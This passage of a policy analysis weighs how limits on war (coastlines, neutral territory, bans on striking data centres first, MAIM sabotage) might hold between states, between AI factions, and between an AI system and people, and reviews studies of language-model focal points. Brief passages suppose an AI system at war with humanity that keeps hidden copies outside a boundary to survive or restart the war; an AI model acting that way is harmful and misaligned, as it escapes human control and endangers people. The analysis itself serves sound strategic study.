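The civilian rule is the better choice for two states, mainly because it can still hold after an accident. Its worst fault is that an attacker can escalate in small steps, from an empty building to one with a night shift, then to the engineers' bus and the engineers' homes, and call each step an attack on the enemy's AI programme. The two states could rule out some of those steps by declaring in peacetime that engineers count as civilians at work and at home, and that threats against their families are a breach. They could also keep ambulance dispatch and hospital records off the machines that train their largest models, so that losing those machines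 would kill fewer people.

An AI faction at war with people would have little reason to accept either rule. People could rely on this limit for their safety only if they also offered to spare something the AI faction wanted to keep.

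## Judging a territorial limit

The third limit confines the fighting to a known territory. Each side can judge whether the other has kept to it solely by where an attack lands, without guessing what a bomber was aiming at or how many people a power cut killed. The rule is harder to apply to AI powers because they can move work from a data centre in one country to a data centre in another within hours.

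### Why armies stop at the water's edge

Schelling's clearest example is Taiwan, where the Nationalist government retreated after losing the Chinese mainland to the Communists in 1949. The strait favours a defender, but Schelling thought it also mattered because it makes the island a single unit. If the Nationalists had given up part of Taiwan, nothing would have marked where their retreat should end, and a foothold on the mainland would have been just as unstable. "Except at the water's edge, all movement is a matter of degree," he wrote. When an army advances ten miles overland, its enemy cannot tell whether it will stop there or go another ten, whereas crossing a strait plainly breaks the limit.

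A conspicuous line also helps a side that is giving way. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent of a sum can come down to 50 and hold firm, but if they come down to 49, the other side will expect further concessions. Similarly, an army can fall back to a river without seeming ready to give up everything, and its enemy can push it that far without seeming to want everything.

The Falklands War of 1982 allows a rough comparison between a coastline and a line drawn on a chart as limits on a war. Britain announced that it would attack Argentine ships and aircraft within 200 nautical miles of the islands. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside that circle, killing 323 people. Britain had warned that it might act elsewhere, but the circle clearly did not confine the war. Britain never bombed the Argentine mainland, even though the aircraft attacking its fleet flew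 from there. The coastline was not the only reason for this restraint, since Britain had few aircraft that could reach those bases and risked losing foreign support by bombing them.

Schelling described an attack across water as a declaration that the understanding is over. That is too strong for small islands, because Altman found that seizing them seldom leads to war. Water makes a breach obvious, but the victim may still decide the island is not worth fighting for.

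### Evidence from new borders

International borders offer a larger test of whether conspicuous lines last. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) assembled a new dataset of borders created by secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They found that states had drawn these borders along earlier administrative frontiers, such as the edge of a province, rather than along the divisions between peoples or the most defensible ground.

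They then compared what happened afterwards. Borders that followed an earlier frontier, whether internal or international, had fewer territorial disputes than other new borders. If a dispute did arise, the risk of a military confrontation was also much lower. The two effects multiply. Suppose that 40 per cent of ordinary new borders lead to a dispute and half of those disputes turn military, which gives a risk of 20 per cent. If following an old line halved both rates, the risk would fall to 5 per cent. (These figures only illustrate the arithmetic.)

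Carter and Goemans argue that an old frontier helps negotiators agree quickly on where the border should go, and helps people on both sides coordinate on it for years afterwards. New borders that follow old frontiers also become stable much faster than other new borders. This fits Schelling's theory, because people can accept a provincial boundary as the border without thinking it fair, as long as they expect everyone else to accept it too.

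But an old frontier may also be cheaper to keep, because courts, police posts and tax offices already stop there. Neighbours on good terms may also find it easier both to accept an existing line and to avoid quarrels later. And the study covers where states put their borders and how long peace lasted on them, so it doesn't show that two armies in the middle of a war would halt at the same place.

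Old lines can cause disputes too. *The Historical Origins of Territorial Disputes* reports that leaders make more claims over former international boundaries that lasted a long time and changed recently. A region with two well-known old boundaries has two focal points, and each side will probably prefer a different one. *Systemic Instability and the Emergence of Border Disputes* (2021) finds that in Europe from 1650 to 1790, historical boundaries affected where states made claims only when the European system was in crisis. A sudden shift of power caused by AI could be such a crisis, and might revive claims to borders that have been undisputed for decades.

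Which lines stand out also depends on what both sides know. European governments knew very little about most of Africa when they began dividing it in the mid-1880s. According to *Endogenous Colonial Borders*, by Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet, these governments learned about existing state frontiers by negotiating with African rulers, and used major bodies of water as focal points. Two modern states can identify such lines more easily, because they share detailed maps and mostly agree on where the borders are.

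### Chips have an address, but models can move

Large data centres suit a territorial rule because nobody can hide them or move them out of danger. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts them with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. The models that run on them are much easier to move. An owner can copy a model's weights abroad and keep running it there if enough chips are free. Most of Amazon's customers did something similar with their data after Iran struck the company's Gulf sites. Training a large model is harder to move because it needs a great many chips working closely together.

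A data centre's location is also a poor guide to whom it serves. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that Ukraine runs its battlefield management system, Delta, on the public cloud, and that Amazon hosts the American military's Maven Smart System. Armies that rent computing this way may be using machines in neutral countries. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* warns that an enemy might then feel compelled to strike far outside the war zone.

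The United States has the most compute at home and also runs much of the rest. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data centre projects elsewhere, in 123 countries. American companies operated 18 per cent of these projects, or 48 per cent by value, and Chinese companies operated 8 per cent, or 5 per cent by value. Only five countries had both American-run and Chinese-run projects. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, and they think their Chinese figures are too low. Even so, a rule that spared third countries would probably protect far more American-run than Chinese-run compute.

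Several governments may claim authority over the same data center. The host government can claim it because the building is on its soil, the operator's home government because the operator is one of its companies, and a third government because its citizens' data is stored there. The warring states can ignore these claims if the limit depends only on where a strike lands. A missile strike on a neutral country would then breach the limit regardless of who owns the chips.

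An attacker that breaches the rule also risks a war with the host state. According to Just Security, Iran began such wars with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. How much this risk deters an attacker depends on the host. During the Vietnam War, the United States bombed officially neutral Laos and Cambodia because North Vietnam moved troops and supplies through them. It did not bomb China, which supplied North Vietnam but could have sent an army, as it had in Korea. Compute in a neutral state is therefore safest if that state or one of its allies can retaliate.

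Neutrality law leaves room for argument about data centres that a warring army uses in a neutral state. A 1907 convention allows a neutral state to let both sides use its public telegraph lines, but forbids it to let either set up a military communications station on its territory. Renting a few thousand chips in a busy commercial data centre is similar to using the public telegraph, but a data centre that serves only the army looks more like a military station. The host may consider a site commercial while the enemy considers it military. Lawfare points out that a state can be attacked merely for hosting foreign forces, even if it has tried to stop them from using its territory for offensive operations.

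### Three boundaries for one war

Suppose a power called Arden is fighting its neighbour Borland over an island. Arden has 100 units of compute, with 60 at home, 25 in an allied state and 15 in a neutral one. Borland has 50 units, all at home. Neither has any on the island, and Arden's ally has stayed out of the war. The table shows what each side would have left if the enemy destroyed all the compute that a given limit allowed it to attack.

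| Limit | Arden keeps | Borland keeps | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack on either homeland** | 60 | 50 | Borland |
| **No attack outside the two belligerents** | 40 | 0 | Arden |
| **No attack outside the disputed region** | 100 | 50 | Arden keeps its lead, but neither side loses compute |

Only Arden has machines abroad, so the homeland limit suits Borland, which risks nothing while Arden's lead shrinks from 2:1 to 1.2:1. The limit to the two belligerents suits Arden because it protects those machines, but Borland would have little reason to keep it. All of Borland's compute is already open to attack, so Arden has no further data centres to threaten if Borland strikes the sites abroad. Borland's main reason to spare them would be fear of the host states.

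If the ally became a belligerent, Arden's protected share would fall from 40 units to 15. Borland might claim that the ally was already taking part in the war because it hosted 25 units of Arden's compute, and Arden would deny it. A rule that depends on who is a belligerent can therefore fail even when both sides agree on where a missile landed.

Arden could also exploit either of these limits by moving its work. If its armed forces need 30 units, their work can run entirely at home under the first limit or entirely abroad under the second. Borland could then bomb Arden's civilian services for weeks without hitting the models that plan Arden's attacks, and would be strongly tempted to break the limit. With the ally in the war, the 15 protected units in the neutral state would meet only half of the armed forces' needs. Moving military work there would also endanger the neutral state. Brookings'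 *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries seeking to harm a rival may increasingly focus on data centres.

Confining the war to the island avoids most of these problems, but Borland has to accept that machines it cannot attack will direct Arden's drones. Enemies tolerated a similar arrangement in the Korean War, when American bombers flew from Japan, Chinese and Soviet fighters flew from Manchuria, and each side largely left the other's bases alone. Both sides had a sanctuary, which made the enemy's easier to tolerate. Borland would have one too, but with half as much compute in it as Arden's, so it might decide that it was losing the island because of the limit.

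### Cables, satellites and digital attacks

Arden can use its 40 units abroad only while it can reach them. Undersea cables carry nearly all the data that passes between continents, and much of their length lies outside any state's waters. Borland could cut them there without attacking any state's territory, so the homeland limit would allow it. The other two limits would forbid it only if they cover the open sea as well as the territory of other states, and enemies who had never discussed the question could easily disagree about whether they do.

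Precedent offers the cables little protection. Britain began cutting Germany's undersea cables within hours of declaring war in 1914, and in October 2026 Iran's security chief threatened the cables serving Gulf data centres, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. Breaches are also hard to judge because anchors and fishing gear accidentally damage cables every year. In December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across several cables in the Gulf of Finland. Finnish prosecutors charged three of its officers, but in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction because the damage occurred outside Finland's territorial waters.

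A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every ninety minutes, passing over allies, enemies and neutral states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of space, and no treaty fixes the height at which a country's airspace ends. Enemies could still adopt a separate rule against destroying anything in orbit. The rule would be simple, and both sides would have a reason to keep it because debris endangers everyone's satellites. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a missile test in 2021, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

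That rule would not protect the equipment on the ground. Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. NotPetya, the malware that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, spread abroad and crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk. Neither Germany nor Denmark was at war. A territorial limit on digital attacks would be much easier to break by accident than one on missiles, because an attacker can usually choose which country a missile hits but may not know where malware will stop.

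### Verdict for each pairing

| | Two states | Two AI factions | An AI system against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable** | Yes, at a coast or settled border | Only if both go by human maps | Only if the AI system goes by human maps |
| **Observable** | Physical attacks yes, digital attacks less so | Physical attacks yes, digital attacks less so | Physical attacks yes, hidden copies no |
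| **Two-sided** | If both have something to lose beyond the line | If each relies on machines beyond the line | Yes, if the AI system can strike beyond the line |
| **Affordable** | Until one side is losing inside the line | Doubtful | More so for the AI system than for people |
| **Free of halfway stops** | Nearly, at the water's edge | No, if copies can spread gradually | No, if copies can spread gradually |
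| **Backed by precedent** | Good, with serious exceptions | None | None |

A territorial limit is a strong candidate when two states are at war, especially over an island. It can also hold after an accidental violation. In October 1950 two American jets strayed out of Korea and attacked a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok. The United States admitted the error and offered to pay for the damage, and the Soviet Union did not retaliate. The limit is weakest where a neutral state hosts military computing and cannot defend itself. States that want to rely on a territorial limit would do well to keep military computing out of such countries and to set separate rules for cables, satellites and digital attacks.

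Two AI factions might rent machines in the same countries, or even in the same building, so a border would not separate them. They could still confine their fighting to one region. But each would have to believe that the other was not preparing its next attack from the rest of the world, and a map would show little about that.

An AI system fighting people would have no homeland to protect unless people granted it one. A boundary around the fighting would still help it a great deal, because any copy outside would be safe. People might refuse to stop at that boundary, because a single copy surviving outside it could restart the war. They might accept the boundary in exchange for a ban on killing, but they would need a way to check that the spared copies were not still directing the war.

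## Judging a rule against striking data centres first

Under the fourth limit, neither side would attack the other's data centres unless its own had been hit. Armies bombed data centres in two wars in 2026, so anyone who proposes this limit has to explain why future enemies would behave differently.

### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes caused fires and power cuts, and the firefighting did further damage. A drone strike nearby damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, but it is unclear whether the drone missed or had another target. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore customer data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

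Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes the Iranian strikes as perhaps the first attacks on commercial data centres by a party to an armed conflict. Russia had already aimed cruise missiles at a government data centre in Ukraine early in its 2022 invasion.

Russia began a wider campaign against data centres in September 2026. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) dates its start to the middle of the month. Meduza dates it to the end, and by then Russian forces were hitting commercial sites. Russia's defence ministry called the strikes "a forced digital detox". By 8 October, they had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies.

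Ukraine then sent drones against Russian data centres, which had not been part of its air campaign before (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). The dates below come mainly from Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The damage reports come mostly from the data centres' owners, who had reasons to say little, and are taken from ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) and KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. The Kaluga figures come from the company that made the drones. The account of the last strike comes from Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*.

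| Date | Owner and place | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| **8 October** | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown |
| **9 October** | Yandex, Kaluga region | Several modules out of action at a 63-megawatt site, the company's largest |
| **11 October** | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown, no injuries |
| **14 October** | Sberbank, Balakovo | Site hit, but the bank reported no disruption |
| **18 October** | VKontakte, St Petersburg | Little disclosed |
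| **By 25 October** | Finance Ministry, Gorodets | Site hit, reportedly home to the national tax database |

The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the Yandex and Sberbank sites at roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity. Most services were running again by early November, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97 per cent of the affected cloud customers' data and permanently lost the rest.

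Ukraine suffered less from the Russian strikes than it might have, because it kept critical data on servers in allied countries. Russia requires companies to store data in Russia. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* reports that Russian firms have since looked for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus.

Iran made its own threat in October, when Mohsen Rezaei, a senior security official, warned that US-linked data centres and AI facilities across the Gulf could become targets if the war resumed. Another official said there would be "no more red lines". In The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), the analyst Alex Vatanka reads such threats as deterrence, meant to make Gulf governments and American companies fear for their investments and press Washington to hold back. Iran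 threatened to hit data centres in response to any renewed attack on Iran, even one that spared Iranian data centres, so it was not offering a ban on striking them first.

### Cloud sites and training sites

These attacks set a bad precedent for data centres in general. They are less informative about the few sites that train the world's leading models, which an AI power would most want to protect and its enemy would most want to destroy.

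The Amazon sites in the Gulf were commercial cloud sites, which store data and run software for many customers. Some Russian sites did this work and also trained AI models. The three Yandex sites housed all three of the supercomputers the company uses to train its models, and Russia's largest supercomputer was due to open at Sberbank's site in 2027. Neither company has said whether the strikes damaged any supercomputers. If they did, Russia will struggle to replace the chips, because American sanctions restrict their sale.

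But Russia does not train leading models. Sberbank puts the country's lag behind the United States and China at up to nine months, while a Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations puts it at three to five years. Sberbank sells AI, so it has an interest in the shorter estimate. The longer estimate is more plausible because the Yandex supercomputers ran on a chip that Nvidia launched in 2020.

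Neither the United States nor China has been publicly reported to have attacked the other's data centres, though covert digital sabotage might never become public. Iran did hit an American company's data centres, but they were in the Gulf, and Iran is not a leading AI power. A rule between the two leaders would therefore not have to overcome a known breach. However, their restraint has not been tested under pressure, because they have not fought a war in which either had a reason to strike.

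### When the law permits an attack

Humanitarian law permits attacks on data centres only if they are military objectives. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough to make a data centre a military objective. According to Just Security, the site itself has to serve the military, or the attacker must have good grounds to expect that it will. So a data centre is a lawful target if it is running a military model or training its replacement, but not if it trained the model before the war and has done nothing for the army since.

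The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat a site as civilian if its status is in doubt. Iranian state television said that Iran had struck the Amazon sites "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that role before it fires. Just Security found no public evidence that any army used those sites, and declined to make a final judgement without more facts, but Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the strikes likely war crimes.

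Most large data centres have many customers, and a building that serves both an army and a hospital is a military objective as a whole. The United States and Israel hold that damage to the civilian servers inside such a building does not count when an attacker weighs civilian harm against military advantage, while the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does. Both sides agree that foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere count, for example if a hospital loses its systems, and that mere inconvenience does not. An attacker can rarely find out which services a building hosts, because owners keep that secret for security.

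Backups complicate the judgement further. UNIDIR maintains that an attacker should assess the advantage of destroying a site without considering copies held elsewhere. Just Security agrees that copies do not make a site immune from attack, but argues that they reduce the advantage of hitting it, and therefore how much civilian harm the attacker is allowed to cause.

Defenders must also take feasible precautions to protect their own civilians from attacks, and many of these have to come before the war. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) notes that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians later. *Before the fighting begins* (ICRC, 2026) makes the same case for military objectives generally. An army can use its own data centres. South Korea's does, so a North Korean attack on the military site in 2017 did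 not affect civilian services. An army can also rent separate modules from a commercial provider. If it has to share a building, it can at least avoid sharing with health records and banks.

The law doesn't ban striking data centres first, so enemies who want such a ban would have to create it themselves. A government that bombs a data centre running its enemy's military AI may be acting lawfully even if no one has bombed a data centre before. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so neither government can justify bombing a civilian data centre by saying the other did it first. Each has to defend its strikes by what the buildings were used for, and both have done so. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines their justifications.

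### The gain from striking first

They would also have to resist a strong temptation to strike first, because a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data centre. In Goldstein's table, mutual restraint is worth .4 to each side, mutual total war .1, and going to total war alone .3. Suppose that "total war" now means unrestricted attacks on each other's data centres, and that striking them first is worth .45 to the attacker and nothing to the victim.

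In a single round, each side does better by crossing the line, however conspicuous it is. A side that expects its enemy to hold back gets .45 by striking and .4 by holding back. If it expects a strike, it gets .1 by striking too and 0 by holding back.

Restraint can survive if the two sides face the same choice again and again, and if a breach ends restraint for good. Let *d* be the weight that a side gives to the next round compared with this one. It is low if leaders are impatient or expect the war to end soon. Averaged over all rounds, with later rounds counting for less, the payoffs against an enemy who holds back until struck are:

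- for keeping to the limit: .4
- for striking first: .45(1 − *d*) + .1*d*, or .45 − .35*d*

The attacker gains .05 in the first round and loses .3 in every later one. Restraint is at least as good when .4 ≥ .45 − .35*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/7, or about .14. A government that cares about next month even a fifth as much as this month meets this condition.

That figure assumes the enemy is certain to hold back too. Suppose instead that the enemy may be planning to strike whatever happens. If it is, a side that waits gets nothing in the first round and .1 from then on. At a weight of one half, restraint is better if the chance that the enemy will hold back is above about 29 per cent. At a weight of .2, that chance has to exceed 80 per cent, and at exactly 1/7 it has to be 100 per cent. A conspicuous line is therefore useful here too.

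### When the victim cannot answer

The calculation assumes that the victim can hit back. If the first strike destroys that ability, the attacker gets .45 in every round. Restraint yields only .4 a round, so it is the worse choice however patient the attacker is.

Between these extremes, let *r* be the probability that the victim can still answer in full. After a first strike, the attacker gets .1 in later rounds with probability *r* and .45 otherwise. Restraint holds if *r* × *d* is at least 1/7. A victim with a one-in-ten chance of answering in full therefore cannot deter even an enemy that values the future as much as the present.

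Russia's strikes did not come close to disarming Ukraine, whose drones reached Sasovo within weeks. An army that needs large models to plan operations and steer its weapons would be in more danger, because a first strike on its data centres would target its means of retaliating. The same problem led the nuclear powers to put missiles in submarines.

Dispersed backup compute is the equivalent for an AI power. In the table below, each site has a 10 per cent chance of surviving a first strike, independently of the others, and any one site can run the models needed for a response.

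| Sites able to run the response | Chance that at least one survives | Lowest weight on the future at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | None is enough |
| **2** | 19% | .75 |
| **4** | 34% | .42 |
| **10** | 65% | .22 |

Backups may also reduce what the attacker gains. If spare sites cut the value of striking first from .45 to .38, restraint becomes the better choice even in a single round, provided each side is more than 83 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

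An army with several data centres can't safely assume that they will fail independently. Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one of its six data centres, and then lost the use of two and part of a third in four days. A single gap in air defences or a shared software flaw can expose every site at once. Sites abroad are less likely to fail at the same time as those at home, but only while the cables to them work and the host government allows them to operate. An army can also keep a way to respond that needs no data centre, such as missiles with ordinary guidance and officers who have practised without the AI models.

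The value of striking first also matters. If it were .7, *r* × *d* would have to reach one half, and even ten sites would protect only against an enemy that gave the future a weight of at least about .77. Few strikes on a cloud provider would be worth .7, but a strike on the only site where a rival was about to finish building superintelligence might be.

### The conflict with MAIM

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM for that last case. It relies on the threat to sabotage any race to superintelligence, with physical attacks on data centres if milder measures fail. A ban on first strikes would require rivals to give up that threat, because the attack has to come before the project succeeds, and the racing state may not have attacked anyone.

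Supporters of MAIM can argue that a ban would protect the state that should fear an attack. A government sure that no one would bomb its data centres could train as dangerous a model as it liked. Once it had superintelligence, it might be able to disarm everyone else and ignore the ban.

The repeated game assumes that the next round will be like this one, but a race ends when one side finishes. Suppose that a side values each round at .9 of the one before, that a first strike would end the rival's project for good, and that in each round there is a chance *h* that the rival finishes and leaves this side with nothing from then on. Over all rounds, striking now is worth .45 + .1(.9 + .81 + …), or 1.35. Restraint is worth .4/(1 − .9(1 − *h*)), which is 4 if the rival can never finish, about 2.1 if *h* is 10 per cent, and about 1.1 if *h* is 30 per cent. Striking becomes the better choice once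 *h* passes about 22 per cent. A ban that both sides sincerely want could therefore hold for years, then fail within weeks if a rumoured breakthrough pushed their estimates of *h* above that level.

The first argument for the ban is that a strike probably wouldn't end the project. Bombs destroy chips and buildings, but the engineers would still have their knowledge, and a copy of the half-trained model may be safe elsewhere. If the strike delays the project by only a year, it is worth much less than 1.35, and the victim will spend that year hiding its next project. The attacker may also be wrong about what the building was for. The threat of a strike also gives a state that is close to success a reason to strike first, before its rivals can stop it. A former official in the Obama administration has already proposed strikes on Chinese data centres, so governments can't dismiss such fears as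 theoretical.

A ban that covers only physical strikes would remove part of the conflict, because rivals could still threaten digital sabotage. But a state that secured its computers well would then be safe from both kinds of attack, and its rivals would have to either keep to the ban despite their fear of losing the race or break it.

The effect of backup sites depends on whether they can train leading models or only run them. A site far too small to train a leading model can still run a copy of a finished one. A state could leave its training sites large and exposed, and disperse only the compute it would need to respond to an attack. Rivals could still interrupt a new training project, but doing so would not disarm the state. This arrangement would give MAIM's supporters most of what they want and remove much of the benefit of a surprise attack. It would not protect the training sites,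 and a government that had spent hundreds of billions on them might not accept leaving them exposed. Its rivals would also need some assurance that the dispersed sites were not being used together to train a new model.

### Could a narrower rule survive?

A narrower rule would spare only the sites that train leading models. The breaches of 2026 have barely weakened it, but it conflicts with MAIM more directly than any other rule, and it protects the most tempting targets. It is also hard to apply. Two of the Yandex sites both trained models and ran ordinary cloud services, and an enemy cannot tell from a satellite image which of these the chips are doing at a given time.

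The opposite rule would protect ordinary cloud sites and leave military AI exposed. It is close to existing law and would spare civilians much disruption. In October the Yandex strikes stopped people in dozens of cities from ordering taxis or using their banks, and courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all bombed ordinary cloud sites, and the rule would give armies a reason to rent space in them alongside civilians.

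A rule could instead apply to all data centres, but only between enemies who have not yet struck each other's. The limit on gas held in Europe even though Italy and Japan had used gas on enemies who could not retaliate in kind, which suggests that such a rule is possible. Iran's strikes resemble the Italian case to some extent, since Iran has far less compute to lose than the United States. Russia's strikes are harder to reconcile with such a rule, because Russia attacked even though Ukraine could retaliate in kind.

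Other governments could conclude from Russia's decision in that war that fear of retaliation in kind is too weak to protect data centres. Or they could conclude from the result that the fear was justified, because Russia lost the use of major sites and had fewer copies abroad to fall back on. American and Chinese planners have even more compute at risk, which should make the second conclusion more persuasive to them. It would be less persuasive to a side that thought its first strike could succeed completely.

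Two enemies might also try to restore the limit after breaking it, though Russia and Ukraine set a poor example that same month. On 11 October President Trump announced that they had agreed to an immediate "energy ceasefire", but gave no details. AsiaOne's *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'* (2026) reports that Ukraine recorded Russian attacks on energy sites after his statement. A similar promise about data centres would have to specify whether it covered the power stations that supply them. Sberbank's site at Balakovo, for example, is close to the nuclear plant that powers it. If the promise protected only the servers, an attacker could still cut the power lines, and an energy ceasefire alone would not prevent the servers from being bombed.

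### Verdict on the six tests

| | All data centres | Only sites that train leading models |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognisable** | Mostly, apart from power supplies and unfinished buildings | No, because one site can do several jobs |
| **Observable** | Physical strikes yes, but enemies may dispute who struck first | Physical strikes yes, the work inside seldom |
| **Two-sided** | If the victim can still answer | Only if both sides have such sites and the victim can still answer |
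| **Affordable** | Less and less as armies come to depend on AI | Not if a rival seems close to superintelligence |
| **Free of halfway stops** | No | No |
| **Backed by precedent** | Bad | None in war |

The word "first" is a weakness that the other limits do not share, because a side that wants to strike can usually cite an earlier incident as its reason. Russia and Ukraine could argue about whether the first strike came in September 2026, with the missiles of 2022, or with some earlier digital attack. Intent can also be unclear, as in Bahrain, where nobody outside Iran knows whether the drone was meant for the data centre.

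The rule also preserves the lead of the side with more compute. The other side might accept this if it expected to lose an exchange of strikes, or if it depended too heavily on its few data centres to risk them.

People at war with an AI system would find the rule very hard to accept. The system runs in data centres, so promising to spare them would mean giving up the surest way to stop it. Two AI factions might need the rule less than states do. If their copies run in the same buildings, neither can bomb the other without losing some of its own machines.

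Two states are the best candidates for a rule against striking data centres first, provided that neither can disarm the other and neither believes the other is about to win a race to superintelligence. Each state can help meet the first condition on its own by dispersing the compute it would need to retaliate and letting the other know that this compute exists but not where it is. The second condition depends on what each state can find out about the other's research, which becomes much harder to check once they are at war.

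## Checking which lines AI systems pick

All four limits depend on both sides noticing the same line. If AI systems advise one side or fight on their own behalf, researchers can test part of this by asking a model the same question hundreds of times and comparing its answers with people's. Language models match one another very well but match people less reliably. A model that identifies a line may also still cross it.

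### Matching people and matching other models

Aharon and colleagues gave more than twenty models the multiple-choice questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered. They asked each model every question 90 times, with the options in three orders. The table shows the normalised coordination index for people and two families of models. An index of 1 is the rate for blind choice. The last two rows show results with an added prompt about local culture.

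| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amsterdam, free choice** | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| **Amsterdam, told to match** | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| **Nottingham, free choice** | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| **Nottingham, told to match** | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| **Amsterdam, told to match, culture prompt** | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| **Nottingham, told to match, culture prompt** | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

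People matched each other's choices far more often when they tried to, while models improved only a little. The models agreed mainly because they were already alike, which helps less when the partner is a different kind of model. A pool of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham.

The models did worst on questions where people relied on everyday knowledge. People trying to pick the same one of five times of the week overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, but the models split between two answers. People chose money from a list of prizes that also included champagne, chocolate, a trophy and nothing, while the models most often chose chocolate. People favoured 2000 from a list of years that also included 1978, 1979, 1980 and 1981. Many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number on the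 list, which few people would notice.

People and models can also both have a high index while favoring different answers. One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People settled on Florida, with an index of 2.88. Models told to pick the option most unlike the others had an index of 2.86, but they settled on Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Each group had found a good focal point, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match.

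More reasoning did not help the GPT-oss models, which can be set to low, medium or high reasoning. The higher settings sometimes lowered the index. The larger model often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option, even though the options were in random order. On the question about years, its reasoning sometimes led it to choose 1978, when Nottingham Forest won the English football league. A government that gives its AI adviser more time to choose a line may get a more ingenious answer, but one that the enemy has not thought of.

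The culture prompt worked better. It told the model that it came from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a person from the same city. Models then chose Saturday night almost every time. The prompt did not fix their answers to the question about Florida. It also requires knowing whose culture matters, which is harder in a war with several governments and armies on each side.

Aharon and colleagues also compared a sample of human answers with a combined sample of answers from people and the larger GPT-oss model. When everyone was told to match, the combined index was lower than the human one by .54 in Amsterdam and by .87 in Nottingham, where it was about 1.31 compared with 2.18 for people alone. If the combined sample was half people and half model, a quarter of the pairs were two people, a quarter were two runs of the model, and half were mixed. The mixed pairs then scored about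 1.03 if the model matched itself only as often as chance (an index of 1), since (2.18 + 1 + 2 × 1.03) ÷ 4 is 1.31. If the model matched itself at 2, the mixed pairs scored only about .53, well below chance.

This comparison puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because it was told its partner was another model. The culture prompt corrected that, and the loss shrank to .09 in Amsterdam and .49 in Nottingham. So even when the model was prompted to match a person from Nottingham, adding its answers to the human ones made a match less likely.

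A bargaining game similar to the board game that the Israeli and Chinese students had played gave a more encouraging result. Two players assigned discs of different values to one player or the other. A player received a disc's value only if both agreed on the assignment, and if they disagreed, each lost a fifth of that value. In pairings based on recorded choices by university students, a person and a model together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. The model played much like a simple strategy that gives each disc to the nearer player. People and models could both use distance, which is modest support for territorial limits.

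### Why models resemble one another

Open-ended questions show the similarity more clearly, because they offer no list to choose from. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people in the United States to name things such as a city, a flower or a positive number. Some could give any answer, some had to match a partner of their own kind, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

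| | Free choice | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of one model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Two different models agreed slightly more often without trying to match than two people did when they were trying. Two AI factions might therefore find a common line more easily than two governments, even if their systems came from different developers. But this similarity is a disadvantage when a side needs to be unpredictable, for example when choosing where to hide its backup compute.

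Shared training data is a likely reason. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, and developers draw on much of the same text, so two models learn similar associations with the word "flower" or "city". Each person has read and lived through only a small part of what that text describes, and that part differs from person to person. Ballestero and colleagues also point to common design features, and some products run on the same model. In their experiment, pairs of models that gave similar answers when choosing freely also tended to match more often when told to match, which fits both explanations. But the experiment did not vary the training data, so it cannot separate the effect of shared text from that of shared design.

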